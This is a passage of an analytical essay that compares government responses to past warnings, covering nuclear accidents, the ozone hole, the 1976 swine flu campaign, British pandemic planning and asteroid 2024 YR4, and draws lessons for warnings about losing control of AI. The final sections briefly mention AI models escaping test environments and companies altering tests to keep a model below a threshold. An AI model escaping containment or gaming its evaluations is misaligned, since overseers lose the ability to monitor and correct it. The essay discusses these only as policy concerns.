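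Incentives can also work against prevention even when everyone means well. Suppose a government can spend $60 million on prevention now or accept a 10% chance of a crisis that would cost it $1 billion. Waiting would cost $100 million on average, but many people would still take the chance because they would probably lose nothing. Woocher expects policymakers, too, to prefer the risk of a large future loss to a certain smaller one today.

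In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues apply this kind of argument to modern early-warning systems, which combine far more data than analysts had in 1994. They think the main obstacle is now an aversion to action rather than weak evidence, and they trace that aversion to badly aligned incentives and a low tolerance for risk. They cite a 2024 International Monetary Fund paper that estimated a return of $26 to $75 for every dollar spent on prevention in countries that had not yet had a conflict. But most of that return goes to the country that avoids the war, while a foreign donor may pay for the prevention and can rarely prove that its money worked.

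Monnier and colleagues also acknowledge faults in the warnings themselves. Many systems detect violence only when it is about to begin, and don't explain its causes well enough to show what would help. This partly supports Meyer and colleagues, who don't dismiss political will either. Meyer concedes that the main explanation may be leaders who cannot deal with uncomfortable advice.

To make a response more likely, Monnier and colleagues recommend clear thresholds for action, procedures that agencies agree on in advance and flexible funding for prevention. Rwanda shows why money and people matter as much as the decision to act. On 17 May 1994 the Security Council reversed itself and authorised 5,500 peacekeepers, but by late July, after the genocide had ended, only about 550 were in the country.

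## Nuclear accidents and the ozone hole

Governments responded very differently to four events between 1979 and 2011 that gave them more than a forecast to act on. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 changed American regulation but produced no treaty. Governments adopted two conventions within five months of Chernobyl in 1986, but only a voluntary plan after the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011. In 1987, they agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported a hole over Antarctica and 13 years after the first warning.

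### Three Mile Island and the treaty that governments refused

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling and part of its core melted. The containment building held in almost all the radiation and nobody was injured, but about 140,000 people left the area.

Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor warned of such an accident. Operators at another plant had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling, and he wrote that the same mistake could be very serious in less lucky circumstances. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that his warning led to no new instructions for operators.

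After the accident, the American regulator changed its rules on operator training, emergency planning and control rooms. The industry set up its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to inspect plants and compare their performance. Companies had a strong motive to cooperate, because another accident at any one plant could have ruined them all.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna that both Cold War blocs had joined, was the obvious place to negotiate a treaty. Its head, Sigvard Eklund, recommended conventions on reporting accidents promptly and on helping the affected country. The agency's Board of Governors rejected both in favor of guidelines, as Fischer recounts in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. France, West Germany, Canada and Britain stressed that nuclear safety was ultimately a matter for national authorities.

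The idea came up again when the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the agency to have a convention drafted. Governments saw the benefits of a binding agreement but expected it to take time, so they decided to develop advisory norms first, according to *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006). Experts met in 1982, and the agency issued guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting in 1985.

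The Option Space, a newsletter that compares past crises to judge what AI warning shots might achieve, argues that Three Mile Island "pointed to no missing international framework". The agency's records contradict this. Eklund had identified the gap and proposed treaties to fill it, but governments thought guidelines were enough.

### Chernobyl and two conventions in five months

The Soviet authorities also had warnings about the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. Accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and at Chernobyl itself in 1982 had exposed serious weaknesses in it. In 1983, specialists at a plant in Lithuania discovered a flaw in the control rods, which operators insert to stop the nuclear reaction. The authorities did little in response. Fischer partly blames a closed system in which lessons led to action only if the people giving the orders understood them.

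On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were running a test with important safety systems switched off when the power surged and the reactor exploded. Inserting the faulty control rods probably made the surge worse. Radioactive material spread across Europe, and the Soviet authorities admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year.

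On 21 May, the IAEA's Board called for two conventions. Experts from 62 countries drafted them in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's member states adopted both on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. One convention obliges a country to report an accident quickly if dangerous radiation could reach another country. The other sets out how countries request and provide help. The reporting convention took effect in October, so the response reached the fourth level, a binding measure, in six months.

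The drafters could work so fast partly because they had the guidelines of 1984 and 1985. Austria's delegate described the task as turning those guidelines into conventions, and said that even this had taken considerable political will. The agency could also bring the Soviet Union into the negotiations because the country was already a member. According to The Option Space, governments would probably have needed years to set up a new forum. That is plausible, but the same agency had been available in 1979, so its existence alone does not explain the speed.

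The most difficult question was whether countries would have to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Until the day before the meeting ended, the American delegate had instructions to oppose even an implicit mention of such accidents. He then accepted an article under which countries "may" report accidents that the convention does not otherwise cover. Several other delegates regretted that this reporting would be voluntary. Italy wanted countries to report any significant release, whether or not it crossed a border, and reserved its position.

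Neither convention required safer reactors, although bad design was a main cause of the disaster. Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which deals with preventing accidents, until 1994. Its drafters left out any reference to the IAEA's detailed safety codes because they feared locking in standards that would soon need to change.

Having a proposal ready therefore affected what governments agreed to as well as how soon. In Kingdon's terms, Chernobyl opened a policy window, and the guidelines on reporting and assistance were the most readily available proposal. They suited the crisis better than the campaign finance bill had suited Enron, since Soviet secrecy had delayed protection for people in other countries. They were also cheap. Brazil's delegate welcomed the conventions' lack of financial implications, and the American delegate was pleased that neither would by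 itself require more money for the agency.

### Fukushima and the shrinking action plan

In 2008, engineers working for the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's defences were designed for a wave of less than six metres. The company asked for further study and did not build higher defences. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake sent a wave of roughly the calculated height into the plant, and three reactors melted down. More than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. An inquiry by Japan's parliament later called the accident man-made.

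Fukushima received the highest rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents, as Chernobyl had. In June 2011, the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, proposed that the agency choose plants at random for safety reviews by foreign experts. It would review perhaps one in ten over three years (IAEA 2011), or some 15 a year out of about 440 reactors worldwide. The plan needed no new treaty because countries would only have to consent in advance.

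Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) followed the idea through successive drafts.

| Stage | What the plan asked of governments |
|---|---|
| June proposal | Consent in advance to reviews of plants chosen at random |
| Earlier August draft | "Commit to periodically invite" reviews |
| Draft of 29 August | Be "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" reviews |

The Board adopted the voluntary version in September. Canada called it "a timid response", and Germany had wanted stricter commitments. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011), a diplomat told the Associated Press that Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Argentina were the main opponents of giving the agency more power. The United States was also content to leave oversight to national regulators. A Western diplomat told Reuters that governments were becoming less willing to act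 together as memories of Fukushima faded.

Switzerland tried again in December 2013 by proposing an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Its single paragraph would have required countries to design plants so that an accident would not contaminate the surrounding land for years, and to apply the same aim when improving existing plants. Two-thirds of the countries voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal. At the conference in February 2015, countries did not reach consensus on the amendment and adopted a declaration of principles instead, according to the IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland to amend the Convention* (2015).

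Diplomats said that Russia and the United States had opposed the amendment (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). According to Swissinfo, the United States generated the most nuclear power and Russia exported the most reactors. The head of the Swiss regulator said that many countries feared the cost of refitting old plants. Opponents argued that national parliaments would take years to ratify an amendment, whereas a declaration could take effect at once. The conference's president, Rafael Grossi, also warned against splitting the members into two groups with different rules. The argument about delay is weak, because governments could have adopted the declaration immediately while they worked on ratifying the amendment. Grossi's concern is more serious, because an amendment would have bound only the countries that accepted it.

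Governments were also considering a harder kind of proposal than in 1986. Conventions on reporting and assistance already existed, and Japan supplied information under the reporting convention. The remaining gaps were in outside inspection and reactor design, where new duties would be intrusive or expensive. Before Chernobyl, the United States had supported a convention on cooperation after accidents, but it opposed the later Swiss amendment.

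National responses to Fukushima were much stronger. Germany decided to close all its reactors by 2022, Italians voted against nuclear power, and many countries tested whether their plants could survive extreme floods and earthquakes. Fukushima changed national policy a good deal, as Three Mile Island had in the United States.

### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were rising into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight would break them down there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer.

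The Option Space says that the chemical industry successfully lobbied against regulation for the next ten years. That is true of worldwide limits, but the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. The warning therefore led to binding national measures within four years, without a visible disaster.

International talks went more slowly. The United Nations Environment Programme brought governments together, but they disagreed about which limits to adopt. The United States and its allies wanted others to ban CFCs in spray cans, as they had already done. The European Community preferred a cap on production, which its manufacturers could meet without closing plants. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cut in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported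 that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption by 1999 and gave developing countries ten more years to comply. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The Vienna Convention had provided for later protocols, so negotiators already had a legal framework for the cuts, but they did not agree on limits until after scientists had reported the hole.

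One explanation for the protocol is that the science became convincing. Another is that the largest producer, the American company DuPont, had found substitutes and stood to profit from a ban. The Option Space gives both explanations but emphasizes the second, saying that DuPont had developed profitable alternatives by the time scientists discovered the hole.

The dates do not fit that account well. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits, but said substitutes were about five years away and would need a market. It waited until March 1988 to promise to stop making CFCs, six months after governments had signed the protocol and days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was also declining outside Antarctica. If DuPont had already had a profitable replacement, it would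 have had little reason to wait.

Scientific certainty does not easily explain the 1987 Montreal Protocol either, because researchers had not yet settled whether CFCs caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates relied on forecasts for the whole ozone layer and set the hole aside. Those forecasts had also changed repeatedly. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but by 1984 its estimate was only 2 to 4%. The hole probably helped bring about the agreement by alarming the public and making the lower forecasts harder to trust.

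The science seems to have come first, and industry's interests seem to have mattered more for how far governments went. Scientific concern made limits likely, which gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, and the prospect of substitutes made cuts more affordable. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely in 1990, when substitutes were closer to the market and the evidence against CFCs was much stronger. National self-interest also helped. American officials estimated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more to the United States than the cuts would cost, even if some other countries did little.

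### Five conditions and four cases

The Option Space proposes five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a crisis. The table applies them to the four events, though several entries are debatable.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
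| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Aligned politics | No | Yes | No | Yes, by 1987 |
| Available solution | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| **New binding treaty** | **No** | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** |

An institution already existed in every case, so its presence cannot explain why the results differed. It may still be necessary, but testing that would require a crisis in which no institution existed. A clear cause does not explain the difference either. Everyone knew which plant had released the radiation in each nuclear accident, yet governments signed the most demanding of the four treaties while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole.

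Whether a solution was available does not explain well why governments acted in some cases and not in others. After Fukushima, governments rejected both Amano's plan and, later, a one-paragraph Swiss amendment. After Three Mile Island, they had a proposal for conventions but no detailed text. The guidelines probably made the response to Chernobyl faster, but a ready proposal evidently fails if powerful governments dislike what it would require.

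Harm across borders could explain all four results. Almost no radiation left the plant at Three Mile Island, and the serious contamination from Fukushima was in Japan. Chernobyl's fallout, however, landed on countries that had no say in how the Soviet Union ran its reactors. CFCs released in any country damage the ozone layer, which protects every country.

Aligned political interests also fit the case, but this explanation partly restates the result, since the signing of a treaty can make governments' interests seem aligned. To test it, researchers would need to establish what each government wanted before the negotiations ended. DuPont's statement of September 1986 is useful evidence of that kind because it came a year before the protocol.

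Four cases cannot identify five causes. Harm across borders and aligned politics have the same pattern in the table, so the cases cannot show which of them mattered, or whether the first produced the second. A match can also arise by luck. If a condition had nothing to do with treaties and were present or absent at random, like a coin toss, it would match all four results one time in 16. With five such conditions, the chance that at least one would match is

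1 − (15/16)⁵ ≈ 0.28,

or more than one in four. The Option Space also chose well-known cases and calls its findings a rough map, not a predictive model. A better test would include many obscure accidents, with someone judging the conditions before learning what governments did.

Comparing the IAEA's decisions after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl is more informative, because the agency and the basic proposal were the same. Governments refused conventions on reporting and assistance after Three Mile Island, which affected only the United States, but adopted them after Chernobyl spread fallout across borders. The harm to other countries is the most likely reason for the change. But in the seven years between the accidents, experts had also written the guidelines, and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the Soviet Union promising more openness, so even this comparison does not isolate a single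 cause.

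## Pandemics and asteroids: plans, false alarms and fixed thresholds

When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded, experts had already written guidelines that diplomats could turn into treaties. Governments can similarly prepare for warnings by deciding beforehand who will receive them, how serious a danger must be before anyone acts, and what would end the alert. The United States had no such rules for a new strain of influenza in 1976.

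### A vaccine for every American

In early 1976, an army recruit with a respiratory illness at Fort Dix, New Jersey, refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. On 12 February, the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in him and three other recruits. Scientists believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and nobody under 50 was likely to be immune. Investigators eventually confirmed 13 cases at the base and estimated that up to 500 men had caught the virus, but they found no human outbreak anywhere else in the world.

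*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written for the health secretary who inherited the problem, reconstructs what happened next. CDC director David Sencer met his advisory committee on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a figure aloud. They did not separate the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be severe. If each chance was 2%, the probability of a pandemic like that of 1918 was 0.04%, and if each was 20%, it was 4%, a hundred times as high.

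One member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and start storing the vaccine instead. A reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered.

Sencer then wrote a nine-page memo with four options:

1. Do nothing.
2. Have enough vaccine made for everyone, buy some of it for people in federal programmes, and leave the rest to the market.
3. Vaccinate everyone through federal and state agencies alone.
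4. Vaccinate everyone through the same agencies and private doctors, at a cost of $134 million.

Neustadt and Fineberg think Sencer framed the first three options so that readers would reject them. In the memo, he described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and gave the government two weeks to decide, because manufacturers had to order the eggs they grow vaccine in. That deadline applied only to making the vaccine, but he set the same deadline for deciding whether to use it.

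The warning became more alarming as it moved up the government. On 15 March, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans in 1976". When President Gerald Ford met his advisers on 22 March, they told him he could not win politically. If there was no pandemic, people would have sore arms just before the election, and if there was one, nothing he had done would seem enough. One adviser considered the memo "a gun to our head", because it would leak if Ford rejected it.

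Two days later, Ford asked a group of scientists for a show of hands. The group included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, rival developers of polio vaccines, but Alexander had not been invited. Every hand went up. Ford offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone with private doubts, but apparently nobody came. One of the experts later regretted keeping quiet.

Ford announced that afternoon that he would ask for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child". He signed the funding into law on 15 April, nine weeks after the laboratory result. Mathews later explained that refusing had seemed impossible because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a chance of only 2% or 5% had not been worth the money.

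### What the false alarm cost

The pandemic never came. By July, most specialists sensed that the odds were falling every week. But when Ford asked whether anything had changed since March, Theodore Cooper, his assistant secretary for health, said that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still "unknown". Cooper gave no numerical estimate that could have fallen, say from 5% to 1%, so Ford heard no reason to stop.

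Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 died shortly after injections at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programmes. The vaccine had not caused the deaths. A CDC official estimated that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so in a campaign of this size some were bound to die soon after an injection. Nobody had explained this to the public or the states in advance.

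A real side effect ended the programme. Cooper suspended vaccination on 16 December after doctors in several states reported Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in people who had recently had the vaccine. By then, more than 40 million people had received it. The risk of the syndrome seemed to be 11 times higher with the vaccine than without it, but still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death was about 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would cause about 380 cases and 20 deaths. The vaccine does not explain why the pandemic never appeared, because swine flu had already been absent worldwide for months before the first injection.

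Sencer lost his job in February 1977. Officials in the new administration thought swine flu had made him less effective, and also that ten years was long enough to run the CDC. Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse the agency of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new. They already had an example from 1978, when some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a modest flu programme "from the same folks who brought us swine flu".

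The damage had limits. In February 1977, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, accepted advice to release flu vaccine for people at high risk, which he had heard at a public meeting from an expert panel that included outsiders. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the affair had little effect on the general public, though they acknowledged that nobody had good information about this.

Making the vaccine was easier to defend than giving it to people. Even at a 2% chance of a pandemic, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the vaccine would prevent more than $6.75 billion of harm should a pandemic occur. Neustadt and Fineberg mainly objected to the early commitment to vaccinate everyone. They would have had the vaccine made at once but delayed mass vaccination until an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size.

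Sencer's staff had considered storing the vaccine but rejected the idea because vaccination takes two weeks to produce immunity, while flu makes people ill within days and can cross the country by plane. If the virus had returned, waiting would probably have led to more deaths. But a written trigger would have given Ford something to check in July, when Cooper could tell him only that the probability was unknown.

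### Britain's plan for the wrong pandemic

Before COVID-19, Britain had much of what Ford's government had lacked: an influenza pandemic stood near the top of the national risk assessment, officials had written a strategy for it in 2011, and they had held exercises. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, concluded that Britain was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, though many people there and abroad had thought it among the best prepared countries in the world. By June 2023, official figures put British deaths involving COVID-19 at more than 225,000.

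The government's only pandemic strategy, dating from 2011, dealt only with influenza. Influenza was a sensible first concern because it is still the biggest predictable threat from any pathogen, but coronaviruses had caused three of the four large outbreaks of dangerous disease since 2000 that stopped short of a pandemic. One expert told the inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. When one arrived, the government virtually abandoned its strategy, and it had no test, trace and isolate system that it could expand quickly.

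Britain gave each type of emergency a lead department, which for a pandemic was the health ministry. But a pandemic also affects schools, borders and businesses, which the health ministry does not run. Preparation involved so many bodies that the inquiry's charts of them became known as "spaghetti diagrams". For emergencies on this scale, Hallett recommended replacing the lead-department model with a Cabinet-level committee chaired by the prime minister or deputy prime minister.

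Pandemic preparation was also hard to fund, because health and social care were already running close to or beyond capacity and a pandemic might never happen. Hallett accepted that only elected politicians can decide whether to spend the money, but argued that COVID-19 had cost far more than preparation would have.

Exercises had revealed weaknesses, but there was no deadline for correcting them. Hallett therefore recommended that governments publish each exercise's findings within three months and an action plan within six. She also recommended that they hold a national pandemic exercise and reassess their emergency strategy at least every three years. These deadlines make neglect easier to see, but a government could publish every plan on time without funding the work.

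In July 2026, the government said that a new pandemic strategy had about £1 billion in funding and that departments would meet their medium-term commitments on biological security by 2028, Defence Online (2026) reported. Hallett also warned against overreacting. Better surveillance produces more false alarms, and a public that has heard too many may distrust the next warning.

### Where AI appears in the British register

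The British government publishes a version of its risk assessment as the National Risk Register. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) explains how officials score the 95 risks in the latest edition, published in July. Each risk gets one score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact. The lowest likelihood score means a chance below 0.2%, and the highest means more than 25%. Officials assess likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. They put the likelihood of a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen at 5 to 25% and rate its impact as catastrophic.

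AI as a whole has no score of this kind. The government classes it as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually does damage, rather than an acute risk, which is a sudden event. AI was already among the chronic risks in the 2023 register, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security* (2023). It also has an entry in the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a separate assessment of 26 such risks. Officials responsible for an acute risk must show how chronic risks could make it worse. For example, the guide to the 2026 register notes that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

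Loss of control fits poorly in the chronic category because it could happen suddenly. In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked in a written question whether the next national register would include it. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the government that the science department's own register of AI risks already covered it. The July edition of the national register added seven risks, including cyberattacks on water systems and interference in democracy, but apparently not loss of control.

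Loss of control is therefore on an official list and has a department responsible for it, as pandemic influenza did before 2020. Unlike pandemic influenza, however, it has no scenario in the national register, which is written for businesses, charities and emergency planners. The government can reply that it prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as power cuts, regardless of their cause. Those preparations would help if a runaway AI damaged the electricity grid, but they would not help anyone regain control of the AI.

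Officials would also have to choose a likelihood score. Experts disagree so widely about the danger that officials could argue for almost any score.

### Do voters reward preparation?

Politicians may gain few votes by preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared natural disasters, federal spending and presidential election results across American counties. The president's party did better where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness. Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

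The $15 figure is an average from past spending, not the result of an experiment. Places that received preparedness money may have differed from the rest in other ways. The return would also probably fall if governments spent much more, since they would run out of the most useful projects.

A later study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) found that voters care about preparedness as much as relief, and that legislators underestimate this, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes work by Bechtel and Mannino, who found that people who oppose spending on preparedness do so mainly because they lack information about its advantages or misunderstand them, not because they have never been through a disaster. If so, explaining the savings may increase public support more than another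 flood would.

Voters could support preparedness when asked and still ignore it on election day. Disaster victims know they need relief, but nobody sees the flood that a levee prevented. Healy and Malhotra used election results, so their study is better evidence of how voters have treated presidents so far. The later studies suggest that a politician who talked about preparedness might do better.

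Ford's advisers faced the opposite incentive. They expected voters to punish a president who had refused to prepare, because he would have turned down a specific request, in writing, a few months before people started dying. A minister who neglects one of 95 entries in a register seldom leaves such clear evidence.

### An asteroid with a 3% chance of impact

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid between about 40 and 100 metres across, large enough to do serious damage to a city. Space agencies had already agreed to issue an alert when an asteroid that is probably larger than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years, according to IFLScience's *Global planetary defense protocols now active following potentially hazardous asteroid discovery*.

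The probability of impact passed 1% in late January. On 29 January, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) sent a formal notice to the UN's space office and to a group of space agencies that plans missions against asteroids. The notice, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), put the probability at 1.3% and listed the regions at risk, which stretched from the eastern Pacific to Africa and beyond.

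The network's steering committee then decided when it would write again, according to IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee*. The table combines the committee's rules with the planning group's next steps, as the European Space Agency (ESA) described them.

| Chance of impact | What happens |
|---|---|
| Rises above 1% | The network notifies the UN and the planning group |
| Stays above 1% | The planning group advises the UN and may study spacecraft missions |
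| Rises above 10% | The network sends a new notice, and planning on the ground can begin |
| Falls below 1% | The network sends an all-clear |

The chance of impact rose to 3.1% in February, a record for an asteroid of this size, and fell to 0.28% two days later, according to Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4’s odds of hitting Earth in 2032*. On 24 February, 26 days after the first notice, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the probability at 0.004% and ruled out any significant chance of impact for the next century.

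An asteroid that is going to miss Earth can look steadily more threatening until shortly before astronomers rule it out, so the rise to 3.1% did not mean that this one was getting more dangerous. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide and lies on that line, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. When the next observations shorten the line again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing.

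With a threshold of 1%, most alerts will be false alarms. If the calculations are sound, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that just reach the threshold will miss. A miss need not embarrass astronomers, because the first notice already implied a 98.7% chance of one. The response also cost little, since it was mainly meetings and telescope time. The more expensive steps remain untested. No government had to pay for a spacecraft or plan an evacuation, and the notices did not require any to do so.

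### Risks that nobody can calculate

Fixed thresholds suit asteroids because astronomers understand the laws of motion. Three separate centres calculated the probability for 2024 YR4, and the network could publish a single figure. A few more weeks of observations were enough to settle whether it would hit Earth. The asteroid also had a known arrival date and could not change course in response to being watched.

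Influenza is harder because, although officials can count cases and map their spread, no laboratory test in 1976 could show how deadly a new strain would be. A threshold based on spread alone can set off too strong a response. In 2009, the World Health Organization declared a pandemic over another swine flu, which did less harm than a typical flu season, according to Hallett. Two Canadian doctors blamed the overreaction on "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans", according to Inside Story. They argued that the organisation had dropped severity from its definition of a pandemic shortly before a virus appeared that met only the new definition.

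Loss of control of AI has no agreed probability, and no observation could quickly reduce an estimate of it to 0.004%. Several years without a catastrophe might mean the danger is small, or only that AI systems are not yet capable enough to cause one. Governments can instead set thresholds for things they can measure, such as a model's hacking ability or its escape from a test environment, and use them to decide which incidents reach a minister. But people will disagree about how closely those measurements track the danger, and a company can change how it tests a model to stay below a threshold.

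Neustadt and Fineberg wished the experts of 1976 had stated probabilities, but found that many doctors thought it unprofessional to put numbers on a guess. Failing that, they wanted advisers to answer Alexander's question of what evidence would change the plan, and to what, before a decision was made. Advisers have reason to avoid the question because it brings out disagreements. One may support vaccination because a mild pandemic seems likely, and another because a severe one seems remotely possible. They can recommend the same programme without discussing the difference, but they would want to end it on different evidence.

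A trigger also has to come early enough to act on. Neustadt and Fineberg conceded that nobody could confirm that a virus like the 1918 flu had returned until people somewhere had died of it. A government with vaccine in storage might accept that delay. With loss of control of AI, the first unmistakable evidence could come too late for people to act on it, so a trigger would have to rely on earlier, less certain signs.
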